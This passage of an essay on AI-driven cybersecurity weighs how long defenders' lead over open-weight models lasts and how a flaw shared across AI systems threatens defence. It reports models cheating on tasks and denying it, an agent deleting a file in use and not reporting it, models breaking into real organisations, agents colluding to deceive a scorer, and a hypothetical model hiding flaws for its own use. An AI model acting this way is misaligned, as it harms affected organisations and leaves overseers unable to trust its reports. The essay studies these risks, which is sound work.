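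Publishing a fix also tells attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how quickly GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model, could exploit flaws revealed this way. It succeeded against six Firefox releases, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each success took 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing. Firefox sends out updates weekly, so attackers can have a working exploit before even a fast-moving developer gets the fix to users. The researchers also spent about $100,000 attacking Google's Chrome, without success.

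A defender with a lead of several months may have only days left once a fix is public. Secrecy can also fail before then. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, had to schedule emergency fixes for two critical flaws after a leak.

### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It was giving its tools to about 200 organisations, but thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools this good. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

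A similar model reached the public sooner than that. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back its weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A model's weights are the numbers that make it work, and anyone who has them can run and modify it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The researchers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques.

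The first Glasswing partners therefore had a little under five months of early access, and those who joined in June had less than three. Everyone else had none and depended on other people's fixes. In October Anthropic opened its advanced cyber tools to qualifying security professionals more generally, but by then attackers could already download GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3 may not have fully matched Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular had the model attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but it was behind those of the leading closed models.

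Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed models, which people can use only through the developer. They usually take an open model's score and find when a closed model first reached it.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates how far open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The open model GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch published the estimate in October, so the comparison goes back to March or April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The lag is longer than the partners' five months because an open model falls further behind every week until a better one replaces it.

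In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open model GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, it matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on a set of simulated networks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the time defenders have to prepare seems to be shrinking.

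*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models on an index of general benchmarks. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
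| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

These figures depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers may tune open models to the public questions, which would explain the difference. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Defenders with access to those models, as the Glasswing partners had, get a longer lead than public results suggest.

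### Leaving dangerous skills out of open models

A developer could try to lengthen the lead by removing cyberattack material from an open model's training data. Suppose a company's last model passed 30% of the tasks in a hacking test, and its new one would pass 90% without this filtering and 80% with it.

Filtering would then double the share of tasks the model fails, from 10% to 20%. That may be worth having, but it would undo only a sixth of the 60-point improvement. If that improvement took six months, filtering would gain defenders about a month. It may be hard to do much better, because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming and reasoning, and nobody can remove those skills without ruining the product. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's abilities to the same skills. Open models are also improving quickly. Before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, Ament and colleagues thought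 early results suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

### A six-month lead and slow patches

Suppose defenders get a model that immediately finds 10,000 serious flaws, and attackers get an equally good one six months later. The patching times below are invented and include the time users take to install the fix.

| Time until users are safe | Share of flaws | Still open at six months |
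|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | 50% | 0 |
| 1 to 3 months | 30% | 0 |
| 3 to 12 months, spread evenly | 15% | 1,000 |
| Never | 5% | 500 |

A six-month lead leaves 1,500 flaws open when the attackers get their model. Half the flaws are fixed within a month, so the time it takes to fix a typical flaw is a poor guide to whether six months is enough. A three-month lead would leave 2,000 open, and a one-year lead would leave 500. A longer lead would not reduce that number, because the last 500 are in systems that nobody will ever patch. Somebody has to disconnect or replace those systems.

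If everyone patched twice as fast, a six-month lead would do as much good as a one-year lead does here. Faster patching may be easier to arrange than another six months of lead, since it doesn't require a rival AI company to cooperate.

An attacker needs only one way in. If an organisation is exposed to 20 of these flaws, and each independently has a 15% chance of still being open, the chance that it has closed them all is about 4%, rising to about 36% with a year's lead. The chances aren't actually independent. A well-run bank will have closed nearly all of its flaws and a neglected water company very few, so the damage would fall mostly on the organisations that were already slowest to close them. Even where a flaw is open, an intruder may still have to get past other protections.

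### The long-run case for defence

Buterin expects software defenders to win eventually, because developers can search their code for flaws before they release it. Developers can also rewrite old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of mistakes, and one repair can protect every copy of a program. Anthropic hopes to give defenders a "permanent advantage".

A second invented example shows how this could be true even if a dangerous period comes first. Suppose that each month before AI, developers add 1,000 serious flaws to the world's software and remove 5% of the existing ones. The total settles at 20,000, of which attackers can find 1%, or 200.

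Defenders then get a powerful model. With it, they catch 90% of new flaws before release, so only 100 get through each month, and they remove 15% of the existing flaws each month. Attackers who get the same model can find 20% of the remaining flaws.

| Months since defenders got the model | Flaws left | Flaws attackers could find with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| 6 | About 8,000 | About 1,600 |
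| 12 | About 3,400 | About 680 |
| 24 | About 1,060 | About 210 |
| Long run | About 670 | About 130 |

A six-month lead is valuable here because when attackers catch up, they have 1,600 usable flaws to exploit instead of 4,000. That is still eight times the 200 that existed before AI, and the number takes about two years to fall back to that level. After that, software is safer than it has ever been, which fits the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, in which attackers benefit first and defenders benefit later.

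### Old systems and slow institutions

The good outcome depends on how fast defenders remove old flaws. If they still catch most new flaws but keep removing only 5% of old ones a month, the total settles at 2,000 and attackers can find 400 of them, twice as many as they could before AI.

Removing flaws will probably be slow. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that a critical flaw in GitLab, a program many organisations use to manage their code, affected versions going back 12 years. Updating wasn't always enough. Alpine Linux, a volunteer software project, upgraded its GitLab server and then discovered that a separate component had left it exposed, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

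Alpine's volunteers at least know a lot about software. A small hospital may have nobody who does, and attackers won't wait for it to catch up. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no company can enforce its safeguards on a model once the weights are public. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that it is too late to keep these abilities from malicious actors and that organisations need to be ready.

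The example also assumes that the attackers' model never improves. Each stronger model will find flaws that earlier ones missed, and defenders will have to start another round of patching with whatever lead they have. These rounds will end only when models can find nearly every flaw, or when developers can prove that the important code has none.

The best evidence so far on what happens when a lead runs out is from October 2026, about two months after GLM-5.3's weights became public. So many critical flaws came to light that people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He said he was nervous about it, though, and conceded that "fine" undersold the expense and disruption. He expects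 turbulence while the industry learns to work differently, and he took reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign of the system working.

Lambert may be right, but nobody can know what would have happened in October without Glasswing. Public services may have kept running because the partners fixed the worst flaws in time, or because criminals were never likely to bring them down. Two months is also a short time for attackers to learn to use a new tool.

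### From criminals to misaligned AI

Some of this also applies to a misaligned AI. Once a flaw is repaired, neither humans nor AIs can exploit it. An escaped copy of today's best model would also fall behind as defenders got newer models, unless it found a way to improve itself. The lag estimates give a rough idea of how quickly it might lose its advantage.

But those estimates are for attackers who have to wait for someone to publish a model. A misaligned AI might be the newest model, and then defenders would have no lead over it. The Glasswing partners benefited because the most capable system was working for them. If that system had secretly been hostile, it could have reported 9,900 flaws and hidden the other 100 for its own use. Leading companies' models have already broken into real systems during tests, so developers can't assume that the strongest model will always work for the defenders.

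Human criminals also have weaknesses that an AI might not share. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes an economy in which people sell access to hacked networks, move the money and trade attack tools. Police can infiltrate these markets or follow the payments. A misaligned AI could do more of the work itself, though it would still need money and hardware. Most criminals also want to get paid, which gives them a reason to leave their victims functioning. October's relative calm is therefore weak evidence about an attacker that wants control and is willing to wait.

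### From software to biology

A software developer can test a fix thousands of times in an afternoon and send it to a billion devices overnight. A vaccine needs laboratory work, trials and factories, and then people have to agree to take it. So *b* and *i* are much larger in biology, and a lead long enough to fix most software flaws might barely be long enough to get a vaccine into trials.

The lead in biology may be no longer than the lead in software. AISI warns that its results apply only to cybersecurity, but The Next Web cites an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks as well and refused none of the hazardous ones.

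Warning people about a biological threat is also less useful than disclosing a software flaw, which the developer can usually repair. Nobody can rewrite the human immune system, and if a newly discovered threat has no treatment, describing it mainly helps attackers.

Defences that don't depend on knowing the particular threat carry over best. Anthropic recommends requiring more than one proof of identity and keeping thorough logs, because these help even when a patch arrives late. Filtering indoor air likewise helps against an unknown germ. But refitting the world's buildings would take years, so most of the filters would have to be in place before a model discovered the danger and gave defenders a six-month lead.

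## Would the stronger side stay aligned?

A head start helps defenders only if the AI that provides it is on their side. The balance-of-power goal depends on the same condition at a much larger scale. It assumes that misaligned systems are a small minority of the world's AI and that people can rely on the majority to act against them. One mistake that affected most of the world's AI at once would make both assumptions false.

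### One system in a hundred

Suppose the world has 100 equally capable AI systems, and each has a 1% chance of being misaligned. On average, one will be. If the chances are independent, a misaligned majority is practically impossible. But if the only danger is a flaw in a training method that all 100 share, there is a 1% chance that all of them are misaligned and a 99% chance that none are. The average is still one. Engineers call the failure of several systems from one shared cause a *common-cause failure*.

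The present world is probably somewhere in between. The middle column below is for a world with four models, each running as 25 copies, where each model has its own 1% chance of being misaligned.

| | 100 separate risks | 4 models, 25 copies of each | One flaw shared by all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number misaligned | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none is misaligned | 37% | 96% | 99% |
| Chance that at least 10 are | About 1 in 13 million | About 4% | 1% |
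| Chance that most are | Less than 1 in 10⁷⁰ | About 1 in 250,000 | 1% |

Ten misaligned systems out of 100 were already too many in the simple model of defence, even with an offence-defence ratio of 1. The world with four models reaches ten most often, because a single flawed model produces 25 attackers.

Someone who holds the purity standard should prefer the shared flaw, since it leaves a 99% chance that no system is misaligned. Someone who wants aligned systems to stay stronger should usually prefer 100 separate risks. The exception is when attacking is so much easier than defending that one misaligned system in a hundred is enough to cause disaster. In that case, separate risks lead to disaster 63% of the time, compared with 1% for the shared flaw.

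A small risk shared by all systems can outweigh the risks specific to each. Suppose each system has a 1% risk of misalignment, of which 0.9 percentage points come from its own flaws and 0.1 from a flaw common to all of them. The chance that aligned systems lose their majority is then 0.1%, almost entirely because of the common flaw, so building more systems doesn't reduce it.

### What AI systems have in common

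Copies of the same AI are the most obvious source of shared failure, because they would all have the same flaws. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky roughly estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equivalent to 5 or 10% of the world's working-age population.

Different companies' models resemble each other too, because the companies train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. A commenter on Barak's essay argued that AIs will be far more alike than people are, and that if developers fail to align them, the different AIs will be misaligned for the same reason.

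AI also increasingly helps build its successors by writing training code, producing examples and grading answers. If a grading model rewards a subtle kind of dishonesty, every model it grades could learn it.

There are also some reasons to expect variety. Companies write different rules for their models and train them differently after the early stages. Another commenter replied that training examples designed for alignment can change an AI's values a good deal. Developers replace their models every few months, so a flaw in one version may be gone from the next.

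### Nearly every model cheats, but some cheat much more

Researchers can't yet measure how likely models are to join together against people. They have measured how often models cheat on tasks, which is a milder kind of misbehavior.

In July 2026, UK AISI published results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, which AISI defined as going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule, though it never prompted them to. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives AISI's cheating rates as ranging from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models wouldn't admit to cheating when asked.

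*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 21 of 22 models cheated on a set of 23 hacking tasks. Cheating accounted for 37% of the passes. A prompt that listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when given an anti-cheating prompt.

These results suggest that the tendency is widespread. Its strength appears to vary enormously, according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tests use 11 environments and repeat each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent told to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using,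 then finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The exact figures are uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among its nearest rivals means little. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Models from the same company also differ a lot, which is good evidence that training can change this kind of behaviour and that the same weakness needn't be equally bad in every model.

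Average cheating rates don't show whether two models cheat on the same tasks. If two models each cheat 10% of the time, independently, both will cheat on the same task 1% of the time, and one can usually catch the other. If the same circumstances lead both to cheat, both could cheat on as many as 10% of tasks, and at that extreme the second model adds no protection. The rates also don't show whether agents would collude, since an agent that cheats to finish its own task may have no interest in helping another system.

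### Seven runs on the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The incidents involved four models in seven runs.

Claude Opus 4.7 produced four of the seven runs and attacked the same company in all four. The model recognised the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target because it shared a name with the fictional target in the exercise. In this small example of shared failure, several copies met the same situation and made the same mistake. One outside partner had built all the tests, so the failures also had a common cause outside the models.

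Anthropic identified two recurring kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

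In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Even 30% would be alarming in a system that people relied on for defence. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models always said first, correctly in this case, that they thought they were in a simulation.

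One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's false conclusion that nothing was real, though other monitors would have caught it. Defence by many AIs depends on them not sharing each other's errors, so the monitor's failure is more worrying than another careless model would be.

These incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, so the search is less reassuring if Claude had the same blind spots as the models it was reviewing. The search did find all four known incidents again, and Anthropic has given the evaluation group METR access to investigate independently.

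Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence, and no goal beyond the assigned task. This is evidence that these models were not plotting, but it is weaker evidence about collusion, because each run involved only one copy of a model.

### How cheating spreads

Systems that start out with different flaws may come to share them once they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The experiments covered six commercial models, but about four-fifths of the agents used just one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

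Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

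A third of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence that told agents the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included that sentence. Among agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence, only 4 of 68 did. A single sentence that many agents read can therefore be a common cause of cheating by itself.

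An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. With one planted cheater and no warnings, the share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

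Other results are more encouraging for people who want AIs to check each other. The reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat was the same model as the agents that had cheated, so copies of a model with different jobs don't necessarily make the same mistake. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating down to 12%. The bad example had little effect on a fresh agent that took over with only its predecessor's notes. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

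Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. A network that mixed different models might therefore have stopped the spread of cheating sooner, but every agent in Vaid's networks was GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid also mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did, so the more resistant models may not always come from the same company.

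The experiments show that a failure can become common after starting in one place, but they don't show agents conspiring. Vaid offers two explanations, neither of which requires a shared aim: agents took the "accepted" label as permission, and the cheat showed them a method that worked. In one experiment, a message from the cheater endorsing the cheat made no difference, while a warning from an honest agent cut the number who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. If the agents had been looking for allies against the rules, they should have responded to the endorsement and ignored the warning. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, so the rates may be quite different in other work.

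### Does competition reward alignment?

Even if most AI systems are aligned now, competition could change the proportion. Barak, who works on OpenAI's alignment team, expects competition to help alignment. In replies to comments on his essay, he argues that alignment will be crucial to how useful AI is, so companies will have a financial reason to spend more on it. For example, companies won't want to give an agent access to their accounts if it might empty them.

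According to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, this is unlikely to happen automatically. It points out that airlines have always had strong reasons to avoid crashes, but the death rate per kilometre travelled still took 50 years to fall by a factor of about a hundred. AI companies may have much less time.

One critic replied that it's easier to build a misaligned AI than an aligned one. The critic expects careful developers to move more slowly and give up some performance, so the most powerful AIs at any given time will be misaligned. How much this matters depends on whether the loss happens once or keeps recurring. Suppose aligned systems start with 99 times the capability of misaligned ones. A one-time loss of a tenth leaves them with 89 times as much. But if the capability of aligned systems doubles every year while that of misaligned systems triples, the lead falls to ten to one in less than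 six years.

Gray Swan's results give Barak some support. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. At least for ordinary cheating, companies don't seem to face a simple trade-off between good behaviour and strong performance.

A second objection is harder to answer with such results. Several commenters said that a deceptive AI, which behaves well only until it can safely stop, would look as useful as an aligned one, and might look more useful because it would have a reason to impress people to gain their trust. Barak agrees that this problem is very important, but he dislikes words such as "faking" and prefers to describe it as a system that follows its instructions in tests but not when it can tell that nobody is looking.

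Picking the best-behaved systems might not help, because it can favour deceptive ones. Suppose 1% of systems are deceptive and never fail a test, while aligned systems fail one test in ten by accident. All of the deceptive systems will pass ten tests in a row, but only about 35% of the aligned ones will, so the deceptive share rises from 1% of all systems to 2.8% of those that pass. Tests would still catch a deceptive system that sometimes slipped, and examining a model's internal workings might reveal deception that its behaviour doesn't show.

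So Barak is probably right that the market will punish failures that customers can see, such as deleted files. But we can't expect it to punish failures that nobody sees until a crisis, and those are the ones that would make the defenders lose their majority.

### How well aligned is enough?

The stronger side doesn't have to be perfect. How good it has to be depends mostly on what its systems do when they fail.

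In the simple model used earlier, attack and defence are equally efficient, a tenth of aligned capability goes to defence, and 1% of the world's AI is misaligned. If supposedly aligned systems stopped working, the defence would hold until nearly nine-tenths of them had stopped. If they joined the attackers instead, one in twelve would be enough to defeat it.

The difference is even greater when attacking is easier. If the offence-defence ratio is 10 and 0.5% of the world's AI is misaligned, the aligned side could withstand half of its systems stopping work, but only about one in 200 changing sides. The majority therefore has to be extremely loyal, even though it can be fairly lazy or incompetent.

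Cheating falls between idleness and betrayal. Suppose defensive agents are patching 10,000 software flaws, and in 4% of cases they report a patch that doesn't work. People will then believe they are safe from 400 flaws that are still open. A second model that checks the patches could reduce that number to 40 by catching nine-tenths of the false reports, but it would catch none if it made the same mistakes as the agents.

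Loyalty can also cause a shared failure. Barak accepts that his emphasis on clear instructions rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. If most aligned systems follow similar rules, a mistake in those rules could make them all do the wrong thing at once. One commenter worried about such a mistake, where every reasonable reading of the rules requires something bad.

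Others in the discussion would therefore train AIs to care about people as well, partly because people can't always put what they want into words. Barak also wants AIs to care about people, but to put clear instructions first. An AI that could overrule a disastrous order could also overrule a sensible one, and if many AIs learned the same mistaken values, they might all overrule sensible orders at once. Either approach could give many AIs the same flaw, so the choice depends partly on whether bad rules or bad values are easier to notice and correct. Bad rules seem easier, since people can read them.

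### Would misaligned AIs trust each other?

Karnofsky thinks a balance of power among many companies and governments wouldn't help if their AIs had goals that conflicted with people's and were willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on how strong all the AIs together were compared with humanity. Easier cooperation among AIs is already one of the exceptions to strategy stealing, but in this case it would lead the AIs that were supposed to defend people to attack them.

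One reader of Karnofsky's essay objected that AIs would have to trust each other before they could collude. People who expect collusion often suppose that AIs could inspect each other's code or prove their intentions. But nearly everything that lets one AI verify another would also help people verify AIs. If an AI could prove to a stranger that it was willing to rebel, its owner could look for the same proof. If AIs planned by messaging each other, an investigator could pose as an AI and ask to join.

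The owner has an advantage here as well, because a company can examine its own model's internal workings as much as it likes, while a rival's AI normally can't. The reader therefore expected that the harder alignment was, the harder it would be for AIs to build trust with each other, which would make a world with easy collusion and hopeless oversight unlikely.

Karnofsky replied that this assumes powerful methods for aligning and examining AI will work, which is still disputed. Another commenter thought a much more intelligent AI would outwit any tools people had. Someone answered that people could also use AI to improve the tools, although this helps only if that AI is trustworthy.

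Large plots would also be fragile if the members had different goals. Suppose each AI that learns of a plan has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. A plan involving 100 AIs would stay secret about 37% of the time, and one involving 500 would stay secret less than 1% of the time. This is a good reason to have defenders from several developers and to give AIs somewhere to report plots.

Some agents have already worked together against a check on their work. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer. This is closer to collusion than anything in Vaid's experiments, but the agents were trying to get a better score. They also wrote their plans where investigators could find them, which is some evidence that cooperation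 between AIs leaves traces.

The argument about trust works best for AIs with different designs and owners. Copies of one model have less need to verify each other, because each can expect the others to reason much as it does. If that model is misaligned, the chance that at least one of 500 copies reports the rest may be close to the chance that a given copy would. If a shared flaw leads all the copies to act against people in the same circumstances, they don't need to trust each other or even communicate.

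## What each goal recommends, and whether both can be pursued

A flaw shared by most of the world's AI would defeat both goals, so both sides have a reason to want time to look for one. But they disagree about how much time to take, and about several other decisions that companies and governments face now.

### Pausing and pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, though they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

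In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei says AI progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building AI. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were so weak that studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

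*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. For the first 60 to 90 days, companies also couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend that wait. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

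The waiting period should appeal to someone who wants to keep aligned systems stronger, because it restricts only one use of the new model. Companies could still use the model to patch software or monitor other AIs. Defenders would get more time with the best model before a better one arrived, as long as competitors waited too.

Someone who wants prevention will probably find the wait too short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that if companies applied the wait to every improved model from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary steps would do less. It is trying a 14-day wait, which would gain two to four weeks if it continued throughout the period of rapid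 progress. It also delayed training its next model by six weeks, which gained perhaps two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the waiting period would provide only a fraction of the year or two that Amodei wants.

Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. So even people whose main aim is prevention fall back on superiority when they can't get an agreement.

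*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman warn that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Keeping aligned systems stronger does not reduce that danger and might increase it.

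### Who has to slow down?

Suppose a careful developer has 80% of the world's AI capability and a careless one has 20%. At full speed, the careful developer's systems have a 20% chance of turning out misaligned, and the careless developer's have a 50% chance. Slowing down halves either developer's chance of misalignment. But if only the careful one slows down, its share falls to 60% and the other's rises to 40%. The table gives the chance of disaster, assuming the two developers' outcomes are independent.

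| | Defence can withstand a misaligned share of 25% | Defence can't withstand either developer's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 20% | 60% |
| Only the careful developer slows down | 55% | 55% |
| Both slow down | 10% | About 33% |

If defenders can cope with the careless developer's original 20% share, a careful developer who slows down alone makes disaster much more likely, because the careless one grows too large to contain. If even one misaligned system would be a disaster, the shares don't matter, and slowing down alone helps a little. In both cases, the best option is for both developers to slow down, so supporters of the two goals can agree on rules for everyone while disagreeing about what one company should do alone.

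The example probably exaggerates the disadvantage of slowing down alone, because followers learn from leaders. One way is through distillation, or training a model on another model's output. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but can't bring them level with it. If so, a slower leader would also slow the companies that copy it, though not those that do their own research.

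A rule that binds everyone needs someone to enforce it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and he doesn't think the AI industry can be relied on to restrain itself. He notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering. VandeHei and Allen write that eleven weeks have passed since Amodei's first essay without a new law.

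David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He says large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses with many small custom models can't. This is a serious objection for people who want defensive power spread among many holders, because a rule that only three companies can afford to follow would leave the other holders with nothing. A law could meet much of the objection by exempting weaker models.

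Buterin himself favours a slowdown. He thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. Some of the hardware security he wants for defence would also help inspectors verify a treaty on advanced chips.

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose a version of pacing that would strengthen defence directly. If automated AI research became dangerous, they would encourage companies to move computing power and researchers out of the riskiest parts of it and into better safeguards, software repairs and wider use of AI in other fields. In the simple model of defence, this raises *s*, the fraction of aligned capability devoted to defence. It also gives alignment researchers more time.

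Fist and Khan also want to extend America's lead, and one reader asked how the country could do this without continuing the research it might need to restrict. It could deny chips to its rivals, which would slow them down instead of speeding up America. But this may also make them less willing to sign any agreement.

### Whether to release weights

The dispute over open weights also intensified in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could download, had nearly matched the best American models, and reports suggested that US officials might restrict such models. On 24 July a large group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories and quotes their main safety argument. They say that closed models can be stolen or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders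 can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They also say that outside researchers can examine open models and find their weaknesses.

Anthropic didn't sign, and Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. But developers can't withdraw weights after releasing them, and it is very hard to monitor how people use them or to keep safeguards in place.

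If a developer finds a hidden flaw in a closed model a year after launch, it can switch the model off the same day. If the weights are public, the developer can publish a warning but can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Barak's defence also depends heavily on monitoring, and a developer can't monitor a model running on somebody else's computer.

Buterin argues for diffusion because he fears the opposite danger, that one actor gets too far ahead for anyone else to resist, so he worries about the attitude that open models are simply bad. The personal AI he wants everyone to have also needs weights that people can download. A closed service could provide similar help, but the company behind it could withdraw it or change whom it served. Still, he says accelerating the most advanced AI isn't good just because somebody does it openly.

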